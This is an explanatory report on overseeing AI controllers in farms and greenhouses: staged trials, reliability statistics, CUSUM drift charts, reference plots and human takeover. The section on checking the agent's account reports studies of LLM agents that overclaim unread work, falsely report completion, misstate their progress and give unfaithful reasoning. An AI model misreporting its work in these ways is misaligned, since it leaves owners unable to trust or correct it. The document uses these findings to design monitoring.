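The first real commands should be ones that come up often, can be undone, and have results that software can check. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, gives this rule, which also suits a greenhouse. An agent could start by adjusting the night temperature within one degree of the usual setpoint, but not by removing young fruits, which can't be put back. The survey also recommends basing promotion on how an agent has used its existing authority, not on how capable its model is, so a newer model with better benchmark scores would not inherit the old one's position. If the agent began taking more actions without supporting evidence, or if the sensor coverage changed, it would return to shadow running.

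The trial block needs a comparable reference plot beside it that stays under conventional control. It also needs a written description of the conditions in which the AI may run. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske et al., 2025) proposes such a description for field machinery. It covers soil, weather and the state of the work, which can change during a job, as when a harvester turns standing wheat into stubble. For an irrigation controller, the description might list the soil types, crops, growth stages and temperatures covered by earlier tests. On a day hotter than any in those tests, control returns to the old schedule.

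For this stage, *BALLAST* proposes another 14 days in which the system would keep twice the normal distance from the safety limits and make changes half as often. A single violation would return the plant to a fixed configuration, and the system would pass after 5,000 changes without one. Passing would show only that the violation rate is no higher than 0.06 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In full operation the system could make a change every two minutes, or 720 a day, so a violation could still happen about every two days. It would also run closer to the limits than it did in the trial. Each time an owner relaxes a limit, the controller enters conditions that its record does not cover, so the limits should widen in steps, with a new trial period after each.

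Before giving the AI full control, the owner should switch it off without warning on an ordinary working day, and again at night. If the conventional controller does not take over, or the person on duty doesn't know what to do, the trial should continue. Multi-year decisions about water are better left to people, even if the trial is faultless.

### What a clean record proves

Setting the chance of n good seasons in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate per season that a clean record still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

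p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seasons without a failure | Failure rate per season could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A controller that ruins one crop in four could still have ten good seasons in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 seasons with no failures, or 473 seasons if there is one failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass. It is not the probability that the system is reliable, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a controller is either good and fails in 1 per cent of seasons, or bad and fails in 20 per cent. If both are equally likely at first, ten clean seasons reduce the chance that it is bad to about 11 per cent.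 If careless development made a bad controller nine times as likely as a good one, the chance is still 52 per cent after the same ten seasons. Clean seasons in the field therefore justify more trust in a controller if good simulator tests and a careful hazard analysis came first.

The formula also assumes that each season is an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars without relying on this assumption. Failures often cluster, for example when a system enters difficult conditions and stays there. An assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can even become less confident after a long run of successes, because the run is also consistent with a system that has long good and bad periods. Similarly, a controller's successes are weak evidence of its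 reliability if it has met only wet years, because it could still fail repeatedly in dry ones.

A simulator can easily run 299 seasons overnight, but any hazard it leaves out will be missing from all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it omits a hazard, such as a disease, that would ruin one real season in three. That possibility alone leaves a 3.3 per cent risk of failure per season, and running more simulated seasons cannot reduce it.

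For parallel plots, which share one season's weather, a rough formula for how many independent tests they are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty plots in one summer are worth about two separate tests. They are still useful for comparing the AI with conventional control, because both sides face the same summer and the weather largely cancels out. Even then, small losses are hard to see. With 48 simulated sites, Ding and Feng could reliably detect differences of between €1.30 and €3.03 per square metre, depending on the comparison, or 4 to 10 per cent of the standard setting's margin. A grower with one trial greenhouse and one reference greenhouse has no realistic chance of detecting a 5 per cent loss in a single season.

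An operating record does not transfer fully to a new site or model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for self-driving cars. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the software is reliable enough and 90 per cent confident that the new setting is no harder than the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new setting, confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises it only to 89.9 per cent, and still more old runs would hardly help because the remaining doubt is about whether the new setting is harder.

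No farm can wait 299 seasons, and no version of a model will last that long. The practical alternative is to limit the damage a failure can do while the model's record is short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this for cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the cars drive more as their record of clean operation grows. A grower with 40 greenhouses could put one under AI control in the first year, three in the second and ten in the third. If the AI ruined a crop in the first year, the farm would lose 2.5 per cent of its production. When the supplier replaces the model, the grower should go back to one greenhouse.

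## Detecting slow failure while the system runs

Starting with one greenhouse out of 40 limits the damage a bad controller can do, but the grower still has to find out that the controller is bad before giving it three more greenhouses. An ordinary alarm system will not detect a controller that lowers each year's yield by 4 per cent.

### Why a slow loss escapes notice

The results that matter, such as a crop's margin or complaints about caked powder, arrive last, after the controller has made thousands more decisions in the same way.

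Changes in weather and prices can also hide the loss, because their effects are much larger. If a field's yield normally varies by 12 per cent from year to year, one good summer can turn a loss of 4 per cent into an apparent gain.

The controller keeps its own sensor reading at the setpoint, so the trend chart that staff look at most often is the one least likely to show that the sensor is drifting. Also, nobody can see how the crop would have grown under different control unless someone grows a comparison crop, as at Bleiswijk.

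Fixed alarm limits miss small deviations that last. *Beyond Thresholds* (2026), a paper on refrigerated storage and transport, gives the example of food kept at 6.5 °C with an alarm set at 8 °C. The alarm never sounds, but the food loses about 40 per cent of its shelf life. An alarm at 6 °C would catch this case, but it would also go off whenever someone left a door open for a few minutes. Software can instead track how much shelf life the food has used. If the food lasts ten days in ideal storage and six at 6.5 °C, each day at 6.5 °C uses up a sixth of its life.

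Power plants have the same difficulty. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) describes a sensor check that works well when a sensor fails outright, but acknowledges that the operators' real problem is slow failure, such as lost calibration.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The standard tool for detecting small, lasting changes is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up deviations over time, so a run of small ones in the same direction eventually counts as much as one large one.

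1. Take a period when the process was healthy, and calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the readings.
2. Convert each new reading x into z = (x − μ) / σ, its distance from the average in standard deviations.
3. Update two running totals, which both start at zero:
   - high = max(0, previous high + z − k)
   - low = max(0, previous low − z − k)
4. Raise an alarm when either total exceeds a limit h.

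Subtracting the reference value, k, each time keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Each total stops at zero, so a long good spell cannot offset a later problem. The textbook design uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose the gas a greenhouse burns per degree of heating gives z values of 0.8, 1.4, 0.3, 1.9, 1.1, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.5 on eight consecutive days. No single value is alarming, since healthy readings often stray that far. The high total goes 0.3, 1.2, 1.0, 2.4, 3.0, 4.1, 4.3, 5.3, and the alarm sounds on the eighth day. The chart also shows roughly when the trouble started, because the total was last at zero just before the first day. Somebody can then look up what changed that week, such as a software update or a new sensor.

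Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, from the statistics software maker JMP, compares the textbook CUSUM with an ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading is more than 3σ from the average.

| Lasting shift | Ordinary chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with daily readings | CUSUM with one reading a year |
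|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 readings | 465 readings | 15 months | 465 years |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 4.6 months | 139 years |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 5 to 6 weeks | 38 years |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10 days | 10 years |
| 3σ | 2 | 2.6 | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 years |

Even with daily readings, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations takes most of a growing season to detect. With one yield figure a year, a shift as large as the normal year-to-year variation takes about ten years to detect. These times are averages, and individual cases vary widely. About half of all false alarms on the textbook chart come within 320 readings.

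An owner who knows what size of shift matters can improve on the textbook settings. The best reference value is half the shift to be detected (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), so k = 0.125 for a shift of 0.25σ. By a standard approximation, a limit of about 12.9 then keeps the false alarm rate the same and cuts the average detection time from 139 readings to about 81. But a shift of 1σ takes 15 readings to detect instead of 10.

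A head start helps when the owner knows when a fault could have begun, such as the day a supplier replaced the model. Both totals then start at half the limit instead of zero. SigmaXL, another software maker, calculates that this cuts the time to detect a 1σ shift from 10.38 readings to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

Slow failures usually grow gradually, a case the table doesn't cover. Suppose the temperature in a greenhouse drifts by 0.03 °C a day, and an independent thermometer records this drift against daily variation of 1 °C. The high total starts to build up on day 17, when the drift passes 0.5 °C, and reaches 5 about 18 days later. The owner gets an alarm after five weeks, when the greenhouse is one degree off.

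The run lengths also assume that the readings are independent and that their healthy average stays constant. Farm data rarely meet either condition. A common way to handle seasons is to predict each reading and chart only the difference between the reading and the prediction. *The Comparison of Three Statistical Models for Syndromic Surveillance in Cattle* does this with weekly milk production, using a one-sided chart to detect only drops. A grower could do the same with gas use, predicting it from outdoor temperature, wind and sunshine.

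Detecting a shift takes more readings when each day's value is correlated with the previous day's. If that correlation is 0.7, as can easily happen during spells of weather, a chart that allows for it needs more than 50 readings on average to detect a 1σ shift, compared with 10 for uncorrelated readings. A chart that ignores the correlation will signal a lasting change after one warm week and give far more false alarms.

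### Choosing what to watch

The choice of measurement affects the detection delay much more than the chart's settings do. Suppose mineral deposits clog the drippers in an orchard block until the trees get 5 per cent less water than the controller ordered. The shifts in this table are invented, but the detection times follow from the run lengths above.

| What the owner watches | How often | Shift caused by the clogging | Average time to an alarm |
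|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yearly | 0.25σ | 139 years |
| Leaf samples | Monthly | 0.5σ | 38 months |
| Water balance of the block | Weekly | 0.5σ | 38 weeks |
| Flow at a given pump pressure | Daily | 1σ | 10 days |

The last measurement is an example of actuator effort, meaning how hard the pumps, valves and heaters have to work to get a given result. A good controller hides a fault in the quantity it controls, but it does so by working its actuators differently, and that remains visible. In the simulations of *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025), a clogging pipe moved a pump running at fixed speed towards higher pressure and lower flow. Soldevila, Blesa and colleagues propose CUSUM charts for two such quantities, the efficiency of a pump and its hydraulic balance. The efficiency is

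efficiency = 9.81 × Q × H / P

with the flow Q in litres per second, the lift H in metres and the electrical power P in watts. A pump that lifts 10 litres a second by 30 metres on 5,000 watts is 59 per cent efficient. If wear raises the power to 5,500 watts, the efficiency falls to 54 per cent, although the field gets as much water as before.

Electricity use can also confirm that a command took effect. *Abnormal Operation Detection of Automated Orchard Irrigation System Actuators* describes a test in which researchers used power draw to infer whether a pump and a valve were really on. Thresholds set by eye removed every error for the pump and worked better for the valve than an automatic rule based on the lowest and highest values. The comparison used only one hour of data, and someone would have to set the thresholds again for every new pump.

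A balance compares what enters part of a system with what leaves it. Weyer and Bastin (2008), in *Leak detection in open water channels*, tested one on a working irrigation channel in New South Wales, Australia. Automatic gates divide the channel into pools and hold the water level in each. Every minute, the software used the flow over the gates at each end of a pool to calculate how much its level should have changed, then subtracted this from the measured change. The difference varies around zero unless there is a leak, which makes it negative on average. A one-sided CUSUM (cumulative sum) test adds up the shortfall and signals a leak when the total passes 15 millimetres.

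Weyer and Bastin simulated leaks by withholding from the software the figures for water that farms were taking from the channel. The chart detected a large offtake, about 20 million litres a day, after 26 minutes and a much smaller one after about 100 minutes. The controllers soon brought the levels back to normal, so an alarm based only on water level could easily have missed both. Even when the model's flow coefficient was wrong by 40 to 50 per cent, the chart missed a leak in only one of five cases, and a slightly tighter limit would have caught it. The recording lasted less than seven hours, too short to show how often false alarms would occur in a season.

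Balances in neighbouring pools can also help distinguish leaks from faulty sensors. Each gate's flow counts as outflow from one pool and inflow to the next. If the gate's reading is too high, water seems to appear in the upper pool and vanish from the lower one, whereas a leak appears as a loss in one pool only. Hutchinson, Guillaume and Raphel (2026), in *Advances in Fault Diagnosis of Water Balance Anomalies*, looked for such opposite patterns over several seasons in an Australian irrigation network. They traced anomalies to leaks, control errors and drifting sensors, and their results agreed well with faults that staff had verified. Sorting the anomalies still takes too much manual work to cover a whole irrigation district in real time.

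Laboratory samples are slower, but they don't depend on the controller's sensors. If a dryer fault shifts powder moisture by 0.5 times the standard deviation of a single sample, testing one sample a week takes 38 weeks on average to detect it. Averaging five independent samples a week cuts this to about nine weeks, because the same shift is 1.1 times the standard deviation of the average.

Remote sensing covers a large area cheaply, but someone has to visit the sites promptly because the images are of little use months later. In *Multispectral Optical Remote Sensing for Water-Leak Detection*, images from September 2019 showed 16 unexplained wet spots along an irrigation network. The researchers could reach 13 of them and ruled out leaks at nine, where weeds had been growing on water left by rain and earlier irrigation. They first visited in April 2020, just after heavy rain, and had to return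 in June.

### What detectors achieve in the field

Most field results with figures for both detection delay and false alarms come from water and weather networks. Similar results for greenhouses and food-processing plants are hard to find.

Benavides-Muñoz and Cheung (2026), in *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main*, created seven leaks in a drinking-water main by opening a valve for 90 to 120 seconds each time, then ran five detection methods on the flow and pressure records. None found the leaks more often than the same number of alarms placed at random would have. Two methods caught six of the seven leaks from the pressure record, but with 560 to 960 false alarms a day.

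Benavides-Muñoz and Cheung then worked out how well the best possible detector could have done with the same flow signal. A CUSUM that already knew the size and direction of the change would need 12 to 29 minutes to detect it, if allowed one false alarm a day. The leaks were much too short for that, so a better algorithm would not have helped. A persistent leak with the same effect on the flow would have been detectable within half an hour. Faults in a slow process last, which gives a detector more time to find them, provided that the chosen signal responds to them at all. The pressure loggers on this pipeline rounded to 0.1 metres of water, and the leaks changed the pressure by less than that.

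Blocked rain gauges are more relevant to farms, since an irrigation controller that gets no record of rain will water too much. Blockages are hard to detect because a blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the correct reading on most days. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, simulated blockages in real records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and compared four methods that check each gauge against its neighbours. The table gives the shortest average detection delay with 5 per cent of gauges blocked, allowing at most a fifth of alarms to be false and at most 5 per cent of blockages to be missed.

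| Method | Oklahoma | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neighbour filter | 50 days | 130 days |
| Kernel regression (weighted average of neighbours) | 16 days | 70 days |
| Joint Gaussian model of the network | 16 days | 75 days |
| Conditional mixture model | 10 days | 20 days |

The trained models clearly beat the simple filter here, because the normal value at one gauge depends in a complicated way on the values at many others. But the best of them needs at least a year of data from a station and each of its neighbours, and can't handle missing readings. The Kenyan network already had a quarterly check against satellite data, with a delay of about 90 days, and the simple filter would not have improved on that.

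Simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones on industrial data. Researchers commonly test detectors on records from two pilot plants, one for water treatment and one for water distribution. *Position* (2024), a critique of such research, found that principal component analysis (PCA) did better on both than more complex neural networks. PCA is a statistical method from the early twentieth century that learns which sensor readings normally change together and flags those that don't fit. The newer results in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) are mixed. On an accuracy scale out of 100, PCA scored 33 against 29 for two neural networks on the distribution plant, but 35 against 42 on the treatment plant. All these scores are low, and each plant's records cover only about two weeks, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the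 methods detect drift over a season.

Simple charts and learned models also work well together. In *Detection of water quality failure events at treatment works*, Riss, Romano and colleagues (2021) put a CUSUM chart on each water-quality signal at a British treatment works. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then learned which combinations of chart alarms meant a real failure. The system detected 82 per cent of past failures with 0.3 false alarms a week, and was more accurate than the water company's fixed thresholds. But it needs a good archive of labelled failures, which a farm with a new controller won't have.

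A few CUSUM charts on well-chosen balances are therefore a sensible choice for the first season. A learned detector is worth adding where the healthy value depends on many other measurements and there is at least a year of clean data.

### Setting the limit

A lower limit gives faster detection but more false alarms. Raising the limit reduces false alarms proportionally more than it slows detection. For a chart with k = 0.5, raising the limit by 1 delays the detection of a 1σ shift by only two readings but makes false alarms almost three times as rare. Similarly, in the Andean pipeline, cutting false alarms from one a day to one in ten days would lengthen the delay of the best possible detector by only about half.

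SAS, a statistics company, lists three ways to design a chart: from run lengths, error probabilities or costs. Costs are the most useful for an owner. Suppose each false alarm costs €150 in technician time, and a real fault of 1σ occurs once a year and costs €50 a day until somebody finds it. With daily readings, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the fault | Cost per year |
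|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 | €1,240 |
| 4 | 169 | 8 | €740 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 | €640 |
| 6 | 1,290 | 12 | €660 |
| 7 | 3,510 | 14 | €730 |

The cheapest limit is roughly

h = ln(365 × F / (2 × n × D)) − 1.2

where F is the cost of a false alarm, n the number of faults a year and D the cost of a fault per day. Here it gives 5.1. If the fault cost €500 a day, the best limit would be about 3, and the owner would have to accept a false alarm every two months. The formula leaves out what happens when staff get so many false alarms that they stop responding, which is a reason to choose a limit somewhat above the calculated one.

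*Early Detection of PRRSV Outbreaks in Breeding Herds* used CUSUM charts to monitor pig herds for a viral disease. Each chart combined two weekly figures, such as deaths before weaning and losses of newborn piglets. The best pairs gave early warning of 86 per cent of outbreaks. A limit of 3.5 produced more detections and fewer misses than a limit of 5.5.

Many alarms will be false even on a good chart. If a chart gives a false alarm every 465 days and a real fault occurs once in three years, about 70 per cent of alarms will be false. With 40 such charts, a false alarm will come about every 12 days. Raising each chart's limit from 5 to about 8.7 brings the whole set back to one false alarm in 465 days, but a 1σ shift then takes 18 days to detect instead of 10.

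### Reference plots

A reference plot shows whether the crop would have done better under conventional control, which no balance or pump chart can show. In this invented example, an AI controller irrigates one block of maize, while irrigation of the block beside it follows the farm's old schedule.

| Season | AI block (t/ha) | Reference block (t/ha) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.1 | −0.9 |
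| 2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 11.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 10.4 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 7.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | 8.9 | 9.3 | −0.4 |

The AI block yields 4 per cent less on average. Its yields vary between 7.3 and 10.9 tonnes with the weather, which would hide the loss from anyone looking only at that block. If the two columns came from unrelated fields, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.85 tonnes, twice the loss, so we couldn't tell the loss from chance by comparing them.

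But both blocks had the same weather each year, so the owner can analyse the yearly differences between them directly. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.39 tonnes. Pairing removes about 97 per cent of the variance, and the standard error falls to 0.39 / √6, or 0.16 tonnes. The loss is then 2.5 times its standard error, which is enough to justify an investigation, though with so few seasons it falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

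Instead of waiting six seasons, the owner could compare six pairs of blocks in one season with about the same precision, but the result would apply only to that year's weather. The owner also has to allow for differences in soil, since one block of a pair may always have been better. The best way to do this is to run every pair under the old schedule for a season first. Swapping the blocks each year also evens out soil differences, but it would hide salt or soil exhaustion that builds up under one controller, so some pairs should never be swapped.

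In the Oklahoma test with 15 per cent of gauges blocked, the joint Gaussian model could no longer meet the limits on false and missed alarms when Tematelewo ignored all neighbouring gauges within 15 kilometres. Rain is unusually local, but any comparison weakens as the weather and soil of the two sites diverge. However, the plots have to be far enough apart that water or pests from one don't reach the other. The reference plot also stops being a valid comparison if staff start copying the AI's settings into it because they seem clever.

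Reference plots cost little. If the AI improves the margin by 3 per cent, keeping 5 per cent of the land on the old schedule gives up 0.15 per cent of the total margin. Farmers will be most tempted to drop the plots after two or three good years, when slow damage could be just beginning to show.

### Watching what the controller does

Changes in the controller's behaviour can show up weeks before they affect the crop. The simplest check is to give the controller the same saved situations every month, while it is disconnected from the equipment, and compare its answers with the first month's. A fixed RL policy should give exactly the same answers, so any difference means that somebody has changed the policy or the software around it. An LLM agent's answers can vary between runs, so each situation needs to be run several times. Its answers can also change because the supplier has updated the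 model without telling the farm, or because the agent's notes have changed.

Suppose the agent is tested on 20 situations, and this month it waters less than it did at first in 16 of them. If the changes were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. Repeating the test without the agent's notes shows whether the notes are causing the change.

The test set should include ordinary days as well as situations with a known right answer, such as a salty field after harvest with spare water in the canal. The software must also keep the tests out of the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent may find last month's answers in its notes and repeat them, and its test results will stay the same even if its decisions in the field have changed.

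Saved situations cover only what somebody thought to save, so the owner should also track the agent's real decisions. Suppose an agent gave a field no water on 30 per cent of days last year, 4 millimetres on 50 per cent and 8 millimetres on 20 per cent. This month the shares are 45, 45 and 10 per cent. One measure of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.15. The average has fallen by more than a quarter, from 3.6 to 2.6 millimetres a day, even though 0.15 looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

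One month is too short to be sure of this. Chance alone produces an average value of about 0.10 with 30 decisions and 0.06 with 90. A cooler month would also change the shares, even if the agent were working properly. The owner can remove most of the weather's effect by running the old controller in the background and charting the AI's command minus the old controller's. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart of that difference responds to the most important case, an agent whose commands move a little further in the same direction every week.

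### Checking the agent's account

Recent evidence shows that owners can't rely on the logs LLM agents write or the explanations they give for their decisions, though reading these is much easier than keeping charts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from office and programming tasks, not farms, but farm agents use the same kinds of models to write the same kinds of reports.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9 per cent of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. A farm agent that reports checking all 40 blocks may similarly have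 opened the data for only 30, so the software should record which data the agent opens.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts coding agents' false claims about their work by type. Of the false claims it catalogues, 69.3 per cent overstate what the work achieved. Often the agent had done some real work but claimed more than that work proved. One agent reported that a program should "start normally" after a test that never used the program's actual services. The equivalent on a farm would be an agent that sends a command to a valve and reports that it has irrigated the field.

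Using another LLM to check the reports doesn't solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the software they worked on. In one set of tasks, agents that signalled completion did so falsely in 75.8 per cent of their failures. The LLM judges for those tasks scored at best 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, because they took long and complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. In another set, confident closing messages misled the judges. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because the agents hardly looked before claiming to have finished, and most daily farm work is easy in this sense.

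Newer models still have this problem. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) asked agents to report which stage of a task they had reached. Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong mid-task reports named a stage the agent had already left. In one version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported its stage correctly every time mid-task, but only 48.1 per cent of the time at the end. Some agents completed the task despite wrong reports, so a good harvest would not prove that the log was accurate.

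Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful as a warning only if it reflects what produced the decision (faithfulness) and a reader can spot trouble in it (monitorability). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each needs its own evidence, and that agents have a further gap between reasoning and action. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), reasoning can mislead because the model made up a justification afterwards, or because the text only helps it to calculate or carries hidden information. No leading developer publishes tests that cover all three. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results, but in different forms, so a buyer can't easily compare them.

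Written reasons are still worth keeping, because software can check many of them against other records:

- If the log says that the east block got 6 millimetres, the water meter should agree.
- If the agent cites a soil moisture of 0.18, the database should contain that reading for that time.
- If it cites a rule or a permission, the text should be in the file that people maintain.
- If it says that it watered because the soil was dry, it should not water when the same situation is replayed with wet soil.

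The last check is the most informative. Suppose the agent orders 6 millimetres of irrigation and cites dry soil, but orders the same amount in eight out of ten replays with the soil reading changed to wet. The reading then had little effect on the decision, however sensible the explanation sounds. Running this check on a few decisions each week takes little computing time. Operators can track the share of failed checks on a separate CUSUM chart to detect a rise.

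## Keeping people able to step in

An alarm helps only if somebody receives it, works out what is wrong and takes over before the harm is done. That person needs five things, and each tends to weaken while the automation runs well. The table uses a pig house whose fans stop at two in the morning as its example.

| What the person needs | In the pig house | How good automation weakens it |
|---|---|---|
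| Noticing | The alarm reaches a phone that is switched on | Months of false alarms have led someone to mute it |
| Understanding | The person can tell a power cut from a bad command | Nobody has followed what the AI was changing, or why |
| Authority | Whoever is on duty may switch the AI off without asking | Overruling a system with a good record feels risky |
| Skill | The person can set the fans and vents by hand | Nobody has done it since last year |
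| Time | The person arrives before the animals die | The farm has dropped the night shift, and one person covers three sites |

### What happens to supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which includes the rare, difficult cases. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot watch attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators in process plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which someone woken by a phone alarm cannot do.

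*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment that measured the loss of attention. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82 per cent. With no other task, they caught nearly all of them. A farm worker who prunes, packs and answers the phone while an AI with constant reliability controls the climate is closest to the volunteers who caught about 33 per cent.

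Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, a grower will remember how to open a vent but may no longer be sure how far to open it on a wet, windy morning.

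The decline can also be quick. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Similar measurements of growers or stock keepers are hard to find, but if their skills declined as quickly, the loss could appear before a single cucumber crop was finished.

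### How long the animals have

In July 2026 an intruder switched off the fans on the first floor of a two-storey poultry barn in Nova Scotia. By morning that floor had reached 37 °C and 10,000 chickens were dead, while the birds on the second floor were unharmed, according to The Canadian Press' *Intruder shut off barn's ventilation fans, killing 10,000 chickens* (2026). Workers noticed the problem by smell when they arrived about 12 hours after the break-in, so apparently no alarm had reached them in time. The intruder had damaged nothing, so a controller could have caused the same deaths with one "off" command.

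A Dutch government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, from its 2012–2013 session lists three technical failures in pig houses over five years, involving 230, 900 and 500 pigs. The government compiled the list from available sources, so it probably missed some cases. The campaign group Varkens in Nood, in *Varkensleed door schadelijke lucht* (2021), gives a toll of at least 3,000 pigs for 2019 alone.

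Fast help can save most of the animals when ventilation fails. In *Varkens bewusteloos na uitvallen ventilatie, 39 dieren overleden*, Burgers describes a house of 800 pigs where the fire brigade brought in fans on a Sunday morning. The firefighters thought that about two thirds of the pigs had died, but most were only unconscious, and 39 died.

Backup equipment failed in some of these cases too. In one, neither the emergency system nor the alarm had worked, according to preliminary findings reported in Pig Business' *Extra stalklimaatcontroles op veehouderijbedrijven*. A Dutch feed company noticed one summer that customers were not receiving alarms when they should have. It blamed wrong settings in almost every case, according to Pig Business' *Periodiek testen alarmeringen zeer essentieel*. Dutch farmers must have an alarm that goes off when the ventilation fails, and must test it regularly.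 In a later answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that farmers are responsible for this and that inspectors check that the alarm exists and works.

An alarm is not enough when the animals could be in danger before anyone can make a repair. In the earlier pig-house example, the temperature could rise by 0.5 °C a minute and the limit was 32 °C, so if the fans stop at 24 °C, the animals have 16 minutes. The person in the other earlier example needed 80 minutes to get the alarm, drive to the site and make the repair. Only an automatic device, such as vents that fall open, can protect the animals until then. The person's job is to test that device beforehand and to deal with whatever it can't fix.

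Irrigation leaves much more time, though lettuces in rockwool may have only hours. On the loam described earlier, the crop starts to suffer once it has used 45 millimetres of water, and the controller waters once it has used 35. If the crop uses 5 millimetres a day, it has two days before it suffers if the pump fails just before watering, and nine if the pump fails just after.

Switching the equipment off is a bad emergency response when animals or plants depend on it. Barn fans remove moisture and harmful gases as well as heat. A greenhouse freezes on a January night without heating, and overheats on a sunny morning if its vents stay shut. The emergency button on a conveyor belt can cut all the power, but the one in a barn needs to disconnect the AI and leave the fans running.

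### Alarms and questions

The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, gives target alarm rates for each operator position in a control room. About 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 a day is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms.

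These rates assume that someone sits at the screens around the clock. Suppose one person supervises 40 greenhouses during an eight-hour day, and the agent in each sends five questions a day. That comes to 25 questions an hour, just over twice the hourly maximum of 12, even though the total of 200 is manageable by the daily figure. If each answer takes three minutes, answering them all takes ten hours.

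Fewer questions can still cause long delays. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and that some take much longer to answer than others:

average wait = answering time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the day spent answering.

| Questions per agent per day | Share of the day spent answering | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
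| 1 | 25% | 1 minute |
| 2 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 3.8 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 5 | 125% | Grows all day |

Even one question a day per agent can be too many if they all arrive together. When a cold front comes in, 40 agents may ask within minutes whether to exceed their heating limit, and the last one may wait two hours for an answer. The software should merge these into one question about all 40 greenhouses. Every question also needs a default action if nobody answers, normally keeping the last approved setting. Urgent alarms need a separate channel so that they don't wait behind a question about fertiliser.

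### When approval adds little

Requiring a person to approve every action is often not the safest form of oversight. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals a week, one of them harmful, and each takes three minutes to review. The reviewer would spend five hours a week on this, and if they caught harmful proposals at the same rate as the volunteers with the steady system, two out of three would still get through. A fixed limit in software would stop the crudest harmful proposals every time with almost no effort.

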